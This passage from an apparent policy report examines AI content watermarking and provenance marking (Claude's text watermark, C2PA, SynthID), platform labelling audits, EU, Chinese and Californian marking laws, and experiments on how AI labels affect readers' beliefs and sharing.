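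Desyatirikov then redesigned the test around 40-digit numbers that differed only in their last digit. The share of Fable 5.1's answers that named one particular fruit varied by about 57 percentage points depending on that digit. The share varied by 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 points on Sonnet 5, neither of which Anthropic had marked yet. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused more often for some digits than for others. This broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the result counted as "inconclusive" under the test's plan.

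By November, after Anthropic had added both older models to its list, Sonnet 5's variation had risen from 12 points to 47, in much the same pattern as Fable's, and the model refused nothing. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no effect, which nobody has explained. The size of the variation proves little, because an unmarked open-weight model produced 59 points on a similar test. The change in Sonnet 5 is stronger evidence because it appeared in the same model after Anthropic said it had marked that model. Desyatirikov considers a keyed watermark the most plausible explanation for the Fable result too, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm it.

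### Whether the watermark makes Claude write worse

When Anthropic first described the watermark, it promised that the watermark would not change the meaning, quality or readability of Claude's answers. Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, rejected this in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), arguing that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. For example, "leap at a chance" differs slightly in meaning from "jump at an opportunity". Gruber wants a model to choose the most precise word every time, and accepts compromises on speed and cost because they benefit the user, but objects that the watermark benefits someone else.

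This objection applies well to the 2023 scheme, and Gruber describes watermarking as that kind of scheme, with lists of favoured and unfavoured words. The bonus makes the model choose a less suitable word more often. Claude's method is harder to fault in this way because an unmarked Claude also chooses between "overcast" and "grey" at random. Anthropic compares the watermark to replacing the dice in a board game with the digits of pi. Gruber could answer that choosing words at random was never good writing, which is a fair complaint about language models, but they do this without a watermark too.

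Anthropic says its own tests found that the watermark had no effect on content, creativity or readability, though it gives no figures. It also cites an experiment in which Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a separate controlled study, people comparing marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. But ratings can miss both serious flaws and small differences in quality. OpenAI's users seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o update in trials, and few people would give a thumbs-down because a model wrote "jumped" where "leaped" was slightly better.

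Desyatirikov cites other studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which watermarks made models less useful for later tasks, weakened their ability to follow instructions, or shifted their behaviour on safety. Those studies came out before Claude had a text watermark, so they show that marking can do harm but not that Anthropic's does. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, describes a further difficulty, that many people who answered Gruber disagreed about how to define or measure quality.

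The evidence suggests that most readers won't notice the watermark in ordinary prose, but "no impact" is too strong a claim. Averaged over all possible keys, the watermark doesn't change a word's chance of being chosen. But Anthropic uses particular keys, so after the same preceding words, the watermark can tilt the choice the same way for every user. If the watermark caused the variation that Desyatirikov measured, someone who asked Claude to pick a raffle winner might get an unfair draw.

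A good test would have experienced editors compare marked and unmarked texts from the same model without knowing which was which. Outsiders normally can't run this test because they have no unmarked texts. But anyone who saved Sonnet 5's answers from before Anthropic began marking them could run it, provided that Anthropic changed nothing else in the meantime.

### The argument for making developers mark output

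AI output is becoming harder for people to recognise, and the people it deceives usually have no dealings with the company that made the model. The developer can easily add a mark when it generates the content. Methods for recognising unmarked content later are much less dependable, and the code's drafters judged them too immature to satisfy the Act. If only one developer marks its output, customers who want to pass off a chatbot's work as their own will prefer a competitor that doesn't. A rule that binds every developer removes much of that disadvantage.

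Google was watermarking text before the Act required it, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent marking. But Anthropic says it introduced Claude's watermark to comply with the Act, which suggests that it would otherwise have waited longer.

The direct cost of marking is a weak objection. Anthropic reports a negligible effect on speed and no increase in price, because the watermark adds no tokens. Testing, record-keeping and running a detector will cost more, especially for a small company, but the code lets such a company use marking tools made by others or build on a model that its developer has already marked. Marking could also make the writing worse for users, which is another reason for independent tests of quality.

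The objection that people who intend to deceive will avoid the mark is harder to answer. Text watermarks are usually added while the model is choosing words, and anyone who runs an open-weight model controls that step and can leave the watermark out. The code asks only that signatories publishing models under open-source licences advise users, in the documentation, against removing metadata marks. Researchers have trained models to produce a watermark by themselves. Such a watermark would be harder to leave out, though further training might weaken it.

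Marks will therefore catch careless people more often than determined ones. They are still useful, because much misleading content comes from people who copy and paste without thinking about its source. But readers may treat unmarked content as genuine when it could have come from an open-weight model, or from a hosted model whose mark didn't survive. A detector that finds no mark should report that the origin is unknown.

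### Free speech, false accusations and stigma

A marking law in the United States would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that states may require advertisers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. A statement that AI made a picture is factual, but a cartoonist could reasonably object that a prominent label spoils the joke or makes honest satire look like fraud. Europe's lighter rule for artistic works would partly address that objection.

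A hidden watermark is easier to defend than a visible label because it conveys nothing to ordinary readers and is applied by the developer, not the author. The developer could still object that the law interferes with its expression by changing how its model chooses words. US law hasn't settled whether a model's output is its developer's speech. Americans who use Claude also receive watermarked text, although only European law requires the watermark.

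False accusations are a more practical worry, and many would follow from correct detections. If someone writes an essay and asks Claude to tidy it up, the result may carry the watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) noted that this can happen even when Claude only proofread, formatted or translated a person's work. Anthropic says the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A teacher who treats a positive result as proof of cheating could punish a student for using Claude as a spelling checker.

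Schools and employers already use detection software that guesses from style. A keyed watermark test is better evidence, because its operator can calculate how often chance would produce a given result. That is a reason to replace the guessing software, but not to rely on a watermark alone. Restricted access is also unfair, because a school can get the detector while a student it accuses may not be able to. A marking law should prohibit schools and employers from punishing anyone based on a watermark alone, and should entitle the accused to see the full result and have someone else repeat the test.

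The watermark could stigmatize people whose use of AI is harmless or even necessary. A worker with dyslexia might use Claude to write every e-mail, and a scientist might use it to write in a second language. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, describes the fear that the watermark will be a "scarlet letter" for anyone who uses AI, but argues that it won't be. Readers can't see the mark, and the detector's result is a matter of degree. This is less reassuring if e-mail programs eventually check every message automatically and display the result. The law could allow detectors for investigating fraud or disinformation while restricting automatic checks on private messages and job applications.

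### Authenticating everything instead

Some critics would instead have cameras, recorders and editing software sign genuine material, and people would treat anything unsigned as unverified. C2PA already supports this, since camera makers use the same standard to record where a photograph came from.

Camera signatures are attractive because honest people, such as photojournalists, want to keep a record that proves where a picture came from, whereas a forger gains from stripping out an AI mark. Leaving the watermark out of an open-weight model wouldn't defeat the system either, because the model's output would still lack a camera's signature.

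But the approach would work only if most genuine material carried a signature, and billions of existing photographs and devices have none. Real pictures taken on old phones would come under suspicion. A witness filming police violence might not want a signed record that could lead back to the camera. A signature can also be accurate but misleading, for example when someone photographs an AI picture on a screen.

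Authentication is even less suited to text. A signature can show that a newspaper published an article, but not that a person thought of the words, because anyone can retype a chatbot's answer. For pictures, the two approaches can share the same metadata, so lawmakers don't have to choose between them. Both would be less effective if websites removed the metadata from uploaded files.

Compulsory marking is therefore easiest to justify for pictures, sound and video from hosted models, because developers can combine metadata with a watermark and a convincing fake can do a lot of damage. For plain text, the benefits are smaller and the risk of falsely accusing someone is greater. A text watermark could still help researchers estimate how many reviews on a shopping site came from a particular model, because an error about one review would hardly affect the total. If lawmakers require text watermarks,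 they should also make developers publish false-positive rates for texts of different lengths and let independent researchers check them.

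## Marks on images and video after they are shared

When the newspaper downloads its picture of a flooded street from Tallis, the file has signed metadata attached and a watermark in the pixels, the two hidden marks in Europe's code of practice. Most people will see a later copy, perhaps a screenshot on Instagram. They will learn that AI made the picture only if one of the marks survives in that copy and the platform checks for it.

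### How C2PA signs a picture

C2PA takes its name from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains the standard. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, explain how it works in a study for Microsoft, one of the group's founders. Tallis would sign its picture in these steps:

1. Tallis's software writes a list of statements about the picture, such as which model made it and when.
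2. The software calculates a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel.
3. It combines the statements and the hash into a claim and signs it with a secret key. A certificate links that key to Tallis.
4. It attaches the signed package, called a manifest, to the file.
5. If the newspaper crops the picture in software that supports C2PA, that software adds a new manifest, which records the crop, refers back to the first manifest and has its own hash and signature.

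When a program later checks the file, it verifies the signature, looks for the signer's certificate on a trust list, and recalculates the hash. If the new hash differs from the one in the manifest, the picture has changed since the last signature.

A valid signature shows who made the statements and that nobody has altered them, but the signer may have lied or made a mistake. The risk depends partly on where the signing happens. A data centre can protect its keys and software well, while the owner of an ordinary PC controls every program on it and could make one sign a false statement. Phones are safer for signing than PCs. Version 2.3 of the standard lets a certificate show how secure the signing device was, but the industry hasn't settled how platforms should explain this to viewers.

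Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't produce a high-confidence record unless it has a secure enclave, a protected area of hardware that its owner can't tamper with. This is a problem for the proposal that cameras should sign all genuine photographs. Expensive cameras for news photographers may include an enclave, but a witness with a cheap camera and no internet connection would have weaker proof, even if their picture mattered more.

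### What an image watermark adds

The best-known image watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which also marks sound and video. An image watermark can usually hold little more than an identification number, but if a file loses its manifest, the developer can use that number to find a stored copy.

A hash comparison is exact, while watermark detection depends on how much of the pattern is left. Suppose that the evidence is spread evenly over a picture. As with the text watermarks in the previous section, the detector's score then grows with the square root of the amount of material. If the whole picture scores 6 and the detector needs a 4, cropping has this effect:

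Half the picture: 6 × √(1/2) ≈ 4.2, so the detector finds the mark

A third of the picture: 6 × √(1/3) ≈ 3.5, so the detector misses it

Real systems are more complicated, but a smaller piece of an image also gives their detectors less data. In July 2026 Reuters made 40 images with Muse Image, Meta's new image generator, and put them through Meta's detector. The detector recognised all 40 originals, according to the Reuters report on GDN Online. After Reuters cropped the images to between about a third and half of their original size, the detector missed 22 of them (55%). Because the sample is small, the true miss rate for such crops could plausibly be from 40% to 70%.

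Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. The crops were heavy but not unusual, since cropping a widescreen picture to fill an upright phone screen keeps only about 32% of it.

Several developers now let the public check for their marks. EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, compared the main detectors in the summer.

| Developer | Hidden marks | Public access | Known gap |
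|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID and C2PA | Through its chatbot Gemini, Chrome and Search | Missed a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image |
| OpenAI | SynthID and C2PA | Website | Can't check video |
| Meta | Its own watermark, Content Seal | Website, in preview | Missed over half of the heavily cropped images |
| ByteDance (TikTok, CapCut) | A watermark and C2PA | Website, in preview | Can miss files with a damaged watermark or no metadata |

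OpenAI adopted its rival's watermark in 2026, but each company's detector still identifies only that company's content. Someone who finds the flood picture online and doesn't know which generator made it might have to try all four detectors, then those of smaller companies.

### Upload, recompression and screenshots

Most marks disappear without anyone trying to remove them. Platforms shrink pictures to save space, and some discard the metadata in the process. The table shows the flood picture at each of the usual steps.

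| What happens to the picture | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper sends the original file | Survives | Survives |
| An editor crops it in C2PA software | Survives, with the crop recorded | Usually survives, but weaker |
| A platform recompresses it and keeps the old manifest | Survives, but the hash no longer matches | Usually survives |
| A platform discards the metadata | Lost | Survives |
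| A reader takes a screenshot | Lost | Often survives |
| Someone photographs a screen | Lost | May be lost |

Young and colleagues recommend that a platform sign the compressed picture and record what it did to it. This would avoid the mismatched hash and give the picture an unbroken history from Tallis to the reader. A screenshot would still break that history, because the phone creates a new file that contains only what was on the screen.

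Deliberate removal is harder to prevent. Young and colleagues cite research that removed hidden watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the picture or sound, including the winning entry in a 2024 contest. They expect sophisticated attackers, such as foreign governments, to be able to defeat every kind of mark. Beginners can already remove visible marks easily. EBU found that internet users had made tools that they say remove SynthID, though their claims are weaker evidence than a contest result.

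*SB 1000* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a state bill, describes watermarking as "in its infancy" and warns that common screenshot and compression tools can strip watermarks relatively easily. That is true of metadata and of fragile watermarks, some of which developers design to break when the picture changes. It is too pessimistic about the best current systems, whose marks often survive this kind of handling. The two kinds of mark in the table fail for different reasons, so a law should require both, as Europe's code does.

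### Which platforms show a label

Even an intact mark doesn't help readers if the platform ignores it. In March 2026 a reporter for Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives the share that each platform labelled. The platforms missed many, and IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, then worked out why.

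| Platform | Share labelled | IPTC's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Labelled everything from OpenAI and Google, but nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Labelled content from OpenAI and Meta, but not from Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | Labelled everything from OpenAI, but missed Meta's images |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's images |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Seems to read Meta's tag but not C2PA |

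The generators labeled their content in incompatible ways. OpenAI and Google both used C2PA manifests but followed different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's, which was simpler. Meta used an older, unsigned metadata tag that IPTC maintains. LinkedIn didn't read that tag, so it missed one of the three generators, which accounts for its 67%. Meta's platform apparently couldn't read C2PA records, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

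These were easy cases because the reporter used well-known generators and wanted the platforms to notice. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who hide their use of AI, but they are a fair test of the companies' promises. Indicator published 516 posts for a first audit in October 2025 and also found repeated failures. By March, every platform except Instagram had improved.

IPTC recommends that generators write both the C2PA record and its own tag, to give platforms the best chance of finding one. Young and colleagues worry about unsigned tags because anyone can edit them. A forger could change the date on a genuine photograph of an old disaster to make it look current. Platforms could still use an unsigned tag to label something as probably AI-made, but never as proof that a camera took a picture. Someone could also add a false AI tag to a genuine photograph, so the platform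 should let the photographer challenge the label.

### Detectors after the rules took effect

The EU's marking duty and California's AI Transparency Act both began to apply on 2 August 2026. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS then looked for public detectors at 13 companies with AI image, video or sound generators. Seven had none, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator.

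Indicator concluded that the seven companies seemed to be breaking the law. This was premature for Europe, because systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. California's rule applied immediately to companies with more than a million monthly users, and the 13 were chosen partly on that basis. The result for the other five detectors is harder to interpret, because a detector would fall short of a perfect score whether it missed one image or most of them. The test also does not show whether platforms have labelled more posts since March.

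Someone who can query a free public detector without limit may learn enough about the watermark to remove or forge it. Young and colleagues recommend extra protection, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to everyone. Lawmakers should therefore let companies limit how often one person can use the tool, while giving journalists and researchers more access.

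### Real pictures that look fake, and the reverse

Young and colleagues examined whether combining marks would make the results more reliable. Besides signed metadata and watermarks, they considered fingerprints, which are short summaries of a picture that stay the same after small changes. Nobody can strip a fingerprint from the file because the developer keeps it in a database. But two different pictures can share a fingerprint, so a person has to check each match.

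They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from the three methods, allowing for attacks and errors. Only 20 justified high confidence, and all 20 fit one of two situations. In one, the file has a valid manifest whose hash matches the picture. In the other, the manifest is missing, but a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches.

The 60 combinations aren't equally likely, and for now most files carry no C2PA record, so this doesn't mean that a third of pictures would pass. Both situations also require an exact copy. Once a platform recompresses the flood picture, the watermark may still lead to Tallis's manifest, but the hash won't match, so the result is low confidence.

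Young and colleagues suggest showing the public only high-confidence results by default, and clearly separating any others. That is sensible for a claim that a photograph is genuine and unaltered, because a small edit can change its meaning, but it is too strict for AI labels. A reader who sees the recompressed flood picture mainly needs to know that it came from an image generator, and a well-tested watermark is good evidence of that. A platform could say that the picture appears to contain AI-made material and has changed since it was made.

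The study's most troubling cases are attacks that use AI labels to discredit genuine images. Someone could use an AI tool to make a trivial change in one corner of a real photograph of police violence. The tool would then accurately record that AI had altered the picture. If a platform reduced that record to a label reading "AI", many viewers would dismiss the whole photograph. A better display would show where the edit was and, if possible, a small copy of the original.

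In the opposite attack, a forger gives an AI picture a false record of having been taken by a camera. A forger with a stolen signing certificate could do this until someone reported the theft and C2PA updated its trust list. The signature would make the forgery more convincing than an unsigned picture, so platforms that trust C2PA records need to receive these updates quickly.

Software that guesses from a picture's appearance whether AI made it can help when there are no marks. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody has tried to fool them. Ready-made detectors did much worse on difficult tests, and deliberate attacks have cut the share of fakes that some detectors catch to below 30%. Even 95% accuracy is too low for automatic labels. If that meant detectors mistook 5% of genuine photographs for AI-generated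 ones, a platform that checked 10,000 real pictures of a flood would wrongly label 500 of them. WITNESS also warns that detection works less well for some faces and languages than for others.

### China's duties on platforms and users

China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025 and cover more of what happens to an image after it is made than Article 50 does. Developers must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and add a visible one to content that could mislead people. Users who post AI content must declare it. The measures forbid anyone to maliciously remove, forge or hide the labels, or to supply tools for doing so.

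Platforms have to look for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. They must use one of three notices:

- If the metadata shows that AI made the content, the notice says so.
- If the metadata shows nothing but the user has declared the content, the notice says that it may be AI-made.
- If the platform finds only other traces of AI, the notice says that it is suspected to be AI-made.

Unlike a simple yes-or-no label, the three notices account well for large differences in the strength of the evidence. If Tallis's picture reached a Chinese platform as a screenshot, the platform could still label it suspected AI content. But a platform can also put this third notice on a genuine photograph that looks too perfect, and the photographer might struggle to get the notice removed.

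The greater danger is surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *India Bets on AI Detection* points out that China also requires real-name registration and activity logs, which together make it possible to trace content to the person who made it. It also criticises China's technical standard for not working with other standards. A democratic country could copy the duty to check for marks without copying the surveillance if the mark identifies the generator and not the user.

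It is unclear how well Chinese platforms comply. No independent audit like Indicator's seems to have covered them, and the number of accounts punished would show how active regulators were but not how many AI pictures still lacked a label.

### California's duties on platforms

California's AI Transparency Act also applies beyond developers, but its requirements take effect in stages. Since August it has required developers to put a hidden mark in AI-made images, video and sound, though not text. The mark must identify the developer, the system and the time of creation, and must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible. Given the research on removing marks, the strength of this requirement will depend heavily on what counts as feasible.

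The legislature revised the Act on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the revision, SB 1000, removed the million-user threshold, so the marking duty now covers small developers too. The revision also dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label. The bill's author argued that visible labels imply that unlabeled content is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that visible labels are the quickest way for people to learn where content came from. Both points are reasonable, and platforms could address the second by detecting hidden marks and showing users a notice.

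That duty begins on 1 January 2027. It will apply to social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), these platforms must check content for provenance data, reliably show whether the data identifies the content as made by AI or captured by a camera, and let users inspect the data. They must not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible.

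Instagram would find it hard to argue that reading C2PA records is infeasible, since LinkedIn already does it. The duty to check for watermarks is less certain, because platforms can ignore marks that don't follow or work with a widely adopted standard, and a company might claim that a competitor's private watermark is such a mark. If a court agreed, a screenshot of the flood picture could lawfully appear without a label even though its watermark had survived. The legislature should close this gap by requiring large developers to let platforms check for their watermarks.

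Each violation can cost $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. If a platform's failure to read the marks counted as one continuing violation, a year would cost the platform about $1.8 million, which is trivial for Instagram's owner. If each unlabelled picture counted, a thousand pictures would cost $5 million a day. Counting each picture would give platforms a strong reason to comply, but it might also push them to label anything they were unsure about.

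The Act is more lenient toward makers of removal tools than China is. ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50* noted in August that the Act does not prohibit distributing them, because an earlier bill with such a ban failed in 2024. A ban would be hard to enforce against free software from abroad, and a broad one could also apply to ordinary editing programs and to researchers who test watermarks. A ban could still stop companies from openly selling removal as a service.

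| | EU, Article 50 | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Hidden marks, including on text | Hidden labels, and visible ones on misleading content | Hidden marks, but not on text |
| Platforms | No general duty to look for marks | Must look for labels and show a notice | The same from January 2027, with a ban on stripping |
| People who post | Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some text | Users must declare AI content | No general duty |
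| Ban on removal tools | No | Yes | No |

Marking rules can also expose people who need AI to communicate. Disability Rights California told the legislature that people with conditions such as ALS, which can take away speech, use AI voices in everyday conversation. A label could make their own words look fake and reveal a disability. SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. After that, the hidden mark must state that the system is assistive, which may reveal the disability the group wanted to keep private. A better rule would let the speaker decide whether the mark says the system is assistive.

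### What voluntary disclosure leaves out

Many platforms still rely on the person who posts to label AI-generated content. Instagram has an optional tag for creators who use AI, but EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* observed that the tag works only if creators choose to use it. Hutchinson (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, that the platform was making creators more responsible for labeling AI images and videos.

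Someone who wants to mislead viewers has little reason to use such a tag, and even a joke can circulate without an explanation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives an example from the 2024 presidential campaign, when Elon Musk shared a video in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice said she knew nothing about running a country. Two days later, Musk said the video was meant as satire. A platform that labeled such videos automatically would not have had to wait for his explanation.

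Any count of undisclosed AI content will probably understate its share, because researchers can count an undisclosed video only if they recognise that AI was used in it. Political campaigns have more reason than most to disclose their use of AI, and anonymous accounts have less to fear from hiding theirs. Campaigns employ lawyers, and a California law, AB 2355, requires clear disclosures on campaign materials altered with AI.

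Hidden marks don't depend on the poster's honesty. If a campaign makes a video with a generator that adds a watermark, and the watermark survives editing, a platform can label the video without the campaign's help. In 2026 YouTube began automatically labelling some undisclosed photorealistic AI content, according to *AI Labels Everywhere*, a guide for marketers (Satish M, 2026). India proposed in 2025 that large platforms ask users whether an upload was AI-made and then use technical tools to check the answer. Platforms should check political advertisements before they run, because a label added after election day is too late for voters.

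## Experiments on what labels do to readers

Noticing an AI label, understanding it, believing the content and acting on it are separate outcomes, and experiments have found that labels can have a large effect on one and almost none on another. For example, a reader may scroll past a newspaper's flood picture without noticing that the platform has labelled it "AI-generated". A reader who notices the label will probably understand that AI made the picture, but may still believe that the street flooded, and may share the post whatever they believe. Similarly, a political advertisement can carry an AI label well before election day and still win as many votes as it would have without one.

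### Noticing a label and knowing where content came from

Researchers know least about whether people notice labels, because most experiments show people one post at a time with the label in plain view. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, held online discussions with 18 people from the US and the EU. Some participants had never heard of AI labels, although large platforms already used them. If only half of an audience notices a label, its average effect should be about half of what an experiment measures, so experiments probably overstate the effect of labels on real platforms.

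People who notice a label nearly always believe it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans for *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each participant read an AI-written argument about one of four public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an "expert AI model" had written the text, told another that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

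*The Disclosure Dilemma* tested public health messages on 1,500 people. Most readers of professional-quality text did not suspect AI unless told. A label roughly tripled the share who knew that AI had written the text, from 31% to 94.6%. Without a label, 39% thought a person had written it and the others were unsure.

In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, 89.3% of the people who saw a false label saying that a human wrote the text believed the label. A forger who can attach a convincing label could presumably mislead most readers too.

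### Whether readers believe labelled pictures less

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested several labels on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first of two rounds, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27.

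A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.27 standard deviations would move someone's belief in a post from the 50th percentile to about the 39th, which is a modest change.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found the same drop of 0.27 with the milder label "AI-generated". In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. In the groups that saw labels, three of the six AI images carried one. Participants rated whether the pictured event had happened, and the label lowered their ratings by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

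The German experiment may have produced a larger effect because of its later date, its location or its mix of real and artificial pictures. Its participants were 31 years old on average, and only four were 65 or older, so it provides little evidence about older people.

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues also surveyed 1,354 people from the US and the EU, who judged 24 posts that each paired an image with a true or false claim. When an AI image illustrated a false claim, people believed the claim 17.9% of the time without a label and 15.1% of the time with one, or about three fewer people in every 100. Most people already disbelieved these posts without a label, which left little room for a bigger drop.

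### Why labelled arguments remain persuasive

In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, AI-written arguments shifted people's support for a policy by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label and people who saw no label differed by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). This result is hard to reconcile with the label removing more than about 1.7 points, or a fifth, of the arguments' effect. The label also didn't noticeably change how accurate people thought the text was.

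Pictures and arguments persuade people in different ways, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the experiments on pictures. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence that the street flooded, and a reader who learns that AI made it loses that evidence. But a reader can still weigh the reasons for paying student athletes after learning that AI wrote them.

The experiment's design may also have kept the label from making the arguments less persuasive. The researchers had corrected factual errors and chosen topics on which few people held strong views, and the word "expert" may have made the AI sound more trustworthy. A plain "AI-generated" label on a dubious claim might reduce persuasion more. But *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports that misleading text about trickle-down economics influenced people whether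 the researchers attributed it to a person or to AI, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

Labels sometimes make text less credible. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, readers who were told at the start that AI had produced a health message trusted the message less and remembered 17% less of its information. Health advice often asks people to accept facts they can't check themselves, which may be why the author mattered more. Telling readers only afterwards substantially damaged their trust in the organisation behind the message, while telling them at the start preserved it. A health agency therefore has a reason to disclose its use of AI even though doing so makes the message less effective.

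In the spring of 2024, researchers in China showed 433 people eight AI-written science posts, half of them false, in the style of the social network Weibo. They randomly added a red notice with the words "was detected as being generated by AI". On a five-point scale, the notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.7, so people rated true and false posts with the notice about equally credible.

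The researchers suggest that many people in China see AI as objective and advanced. Some of their data fit this explanation, because on one of the two topics the notice raised the believability of false posts less among people who disliked AI. But the experiment included only four false posts, and the researchers had chosen ones that earlier readers found hard to believe, which left plenty of room for the ratings to rise. Lawmakers shouldn't rely on the result until someone repeats it with many more posts. Still, it is a useful warning that the effect of the word "AI" may depend on what readers think of AI, which can change.

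### What people do after seeing a label

People can doubt a post and share it anyway, perhaps because it is funny. In both rounds of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiment, the "AI-Generated" label made people believe the post less but did not clearly change whether they said they would share it. In the first round, the change in intended sharing was −0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.08. The labels "Manipulated" and "False" did reduce intended sharing in that round. To slow the spread of a fake, a warning about its content probably works better than a notice about its origin.

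*How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* similarly reports that labels made AI videos seem less authentic but did not directly change whether people trusted them or intended to share them.

| Experiment | Content | Effect of an AI label on belief | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments | No clear change in perceived accuracy | No clear change in opinions or intended sharing |
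| Wittenberg and colleagues | Misleading AI images | Fell | No clear change in intended sharing |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | AI images among news photographs | Fell | Not measured |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | True and false claims with images | Fell for claims with AI images, whether true or false | Not measured |
| *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* | AI videos | Perceived authenticity fell | No direct change in intended sharing |
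| Chinese experiment | True and false science posts | Fell for true posts, rose for false ones | Not measured |

These experiments asked people what they would do but did not observe their behavior. A platform that has not yet introduced labels could show them to a random half of its users, then compare how often each half shares the same posts.

### What a missing label should tell a reader

Suppose that 20% of the images on a platform are AI-made, and that the platform labels 30% of those and never labels a genuine photograph by mistake. In every 100 images, 6 AI-made images have a label, 14 AI-made images have none, and 80 genuine photographs have none. The chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made is:

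14 ÷ (14 + 80) = 14/94 ≈ 15%

A reader who knew only that a fifth of all images were AI-made would start from 20%, so the missing label should reassure them very little. If the platform labels 90% of AI images instead, only two go unlabelled:

2 ÷ (2 + 80) = 2/82 ≈ 2.4%

At that level, a missing label is good evidence that a person made the image. In Indicator's March 2026 test, platforms labelled between 14% and 67% of the AI content.

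Pawelczyk and colleagues found that participants who saw labels on some images rated the unlabelled ones as slightly more authentic, by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase was about a fifth the size of the label's direct effect.

Participants had reason to become slightly more confident that unlabelled images were genuine, because half of the 12 images were AI-made but only a third of the nine unlabelled ones were. Someone who knew those proportions and couldn't see the pictures should have become 17 percentage points more confident that an unlabelled image was genuine. If the rating scale is treated as a probability, participants' confidence rose by only about two points. The comparison is rough because they didn't know the proportions and could judge each picture by its appearance, but it doesn't suggest that they read too much into a missing label.

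Even a small rise matters when most AI images have no label. Let *c* be the share of AI images that a platform labels. Labels lower belief in that share by 0.09 and raise belief in the rest by 0.019. The two effects cancel out when:

0.09 × *c* = 0.019 × (1 − *c*)

*c* ≈ 17%

If the platform labels a smaller share than that, its labels would on balance make people believe AI images more. The rise was smaller for unlabelled AI images (0.011) than for real photographs (0.024), though the difference could be due to chance. Using 0.011 in the equation lowers the break-even point to about 11%. Instagram's 14% in Indicator's test falls between the two estimates, so it is unclear whether labels at that rate would do more good than harm. The calculation also assumes the rise would be the same on a platform where people rarely saw a label, but it would probably be smaller there.

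### Origin is not truth

Suppose a street floods this morning and the newspaper reports it accurately, with a labelled Tallis picture. Someone else posts a genuine photograph of a 2013 flood and claims it shows a different town today. That post rightly has no AI label, because the photograph is real. A reader who uses labels to judge whether a claim is true will doubt the newspaper's report and believe the false post.

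Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed their survey to detect this mistake. One group saw no labels, another saw accurate labels, and the last saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts. Compared with the group without labels, the other two groups changed their judgments as follows.

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI image | Believed it less | Believed it less |
| Human-made image | No clear change | Believed it more |

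Only the drop in belief in false claims with AI images was an improvement. To find the overall effect, the researchers calculated how well people could tell true claims from false ones. The standard measure is:

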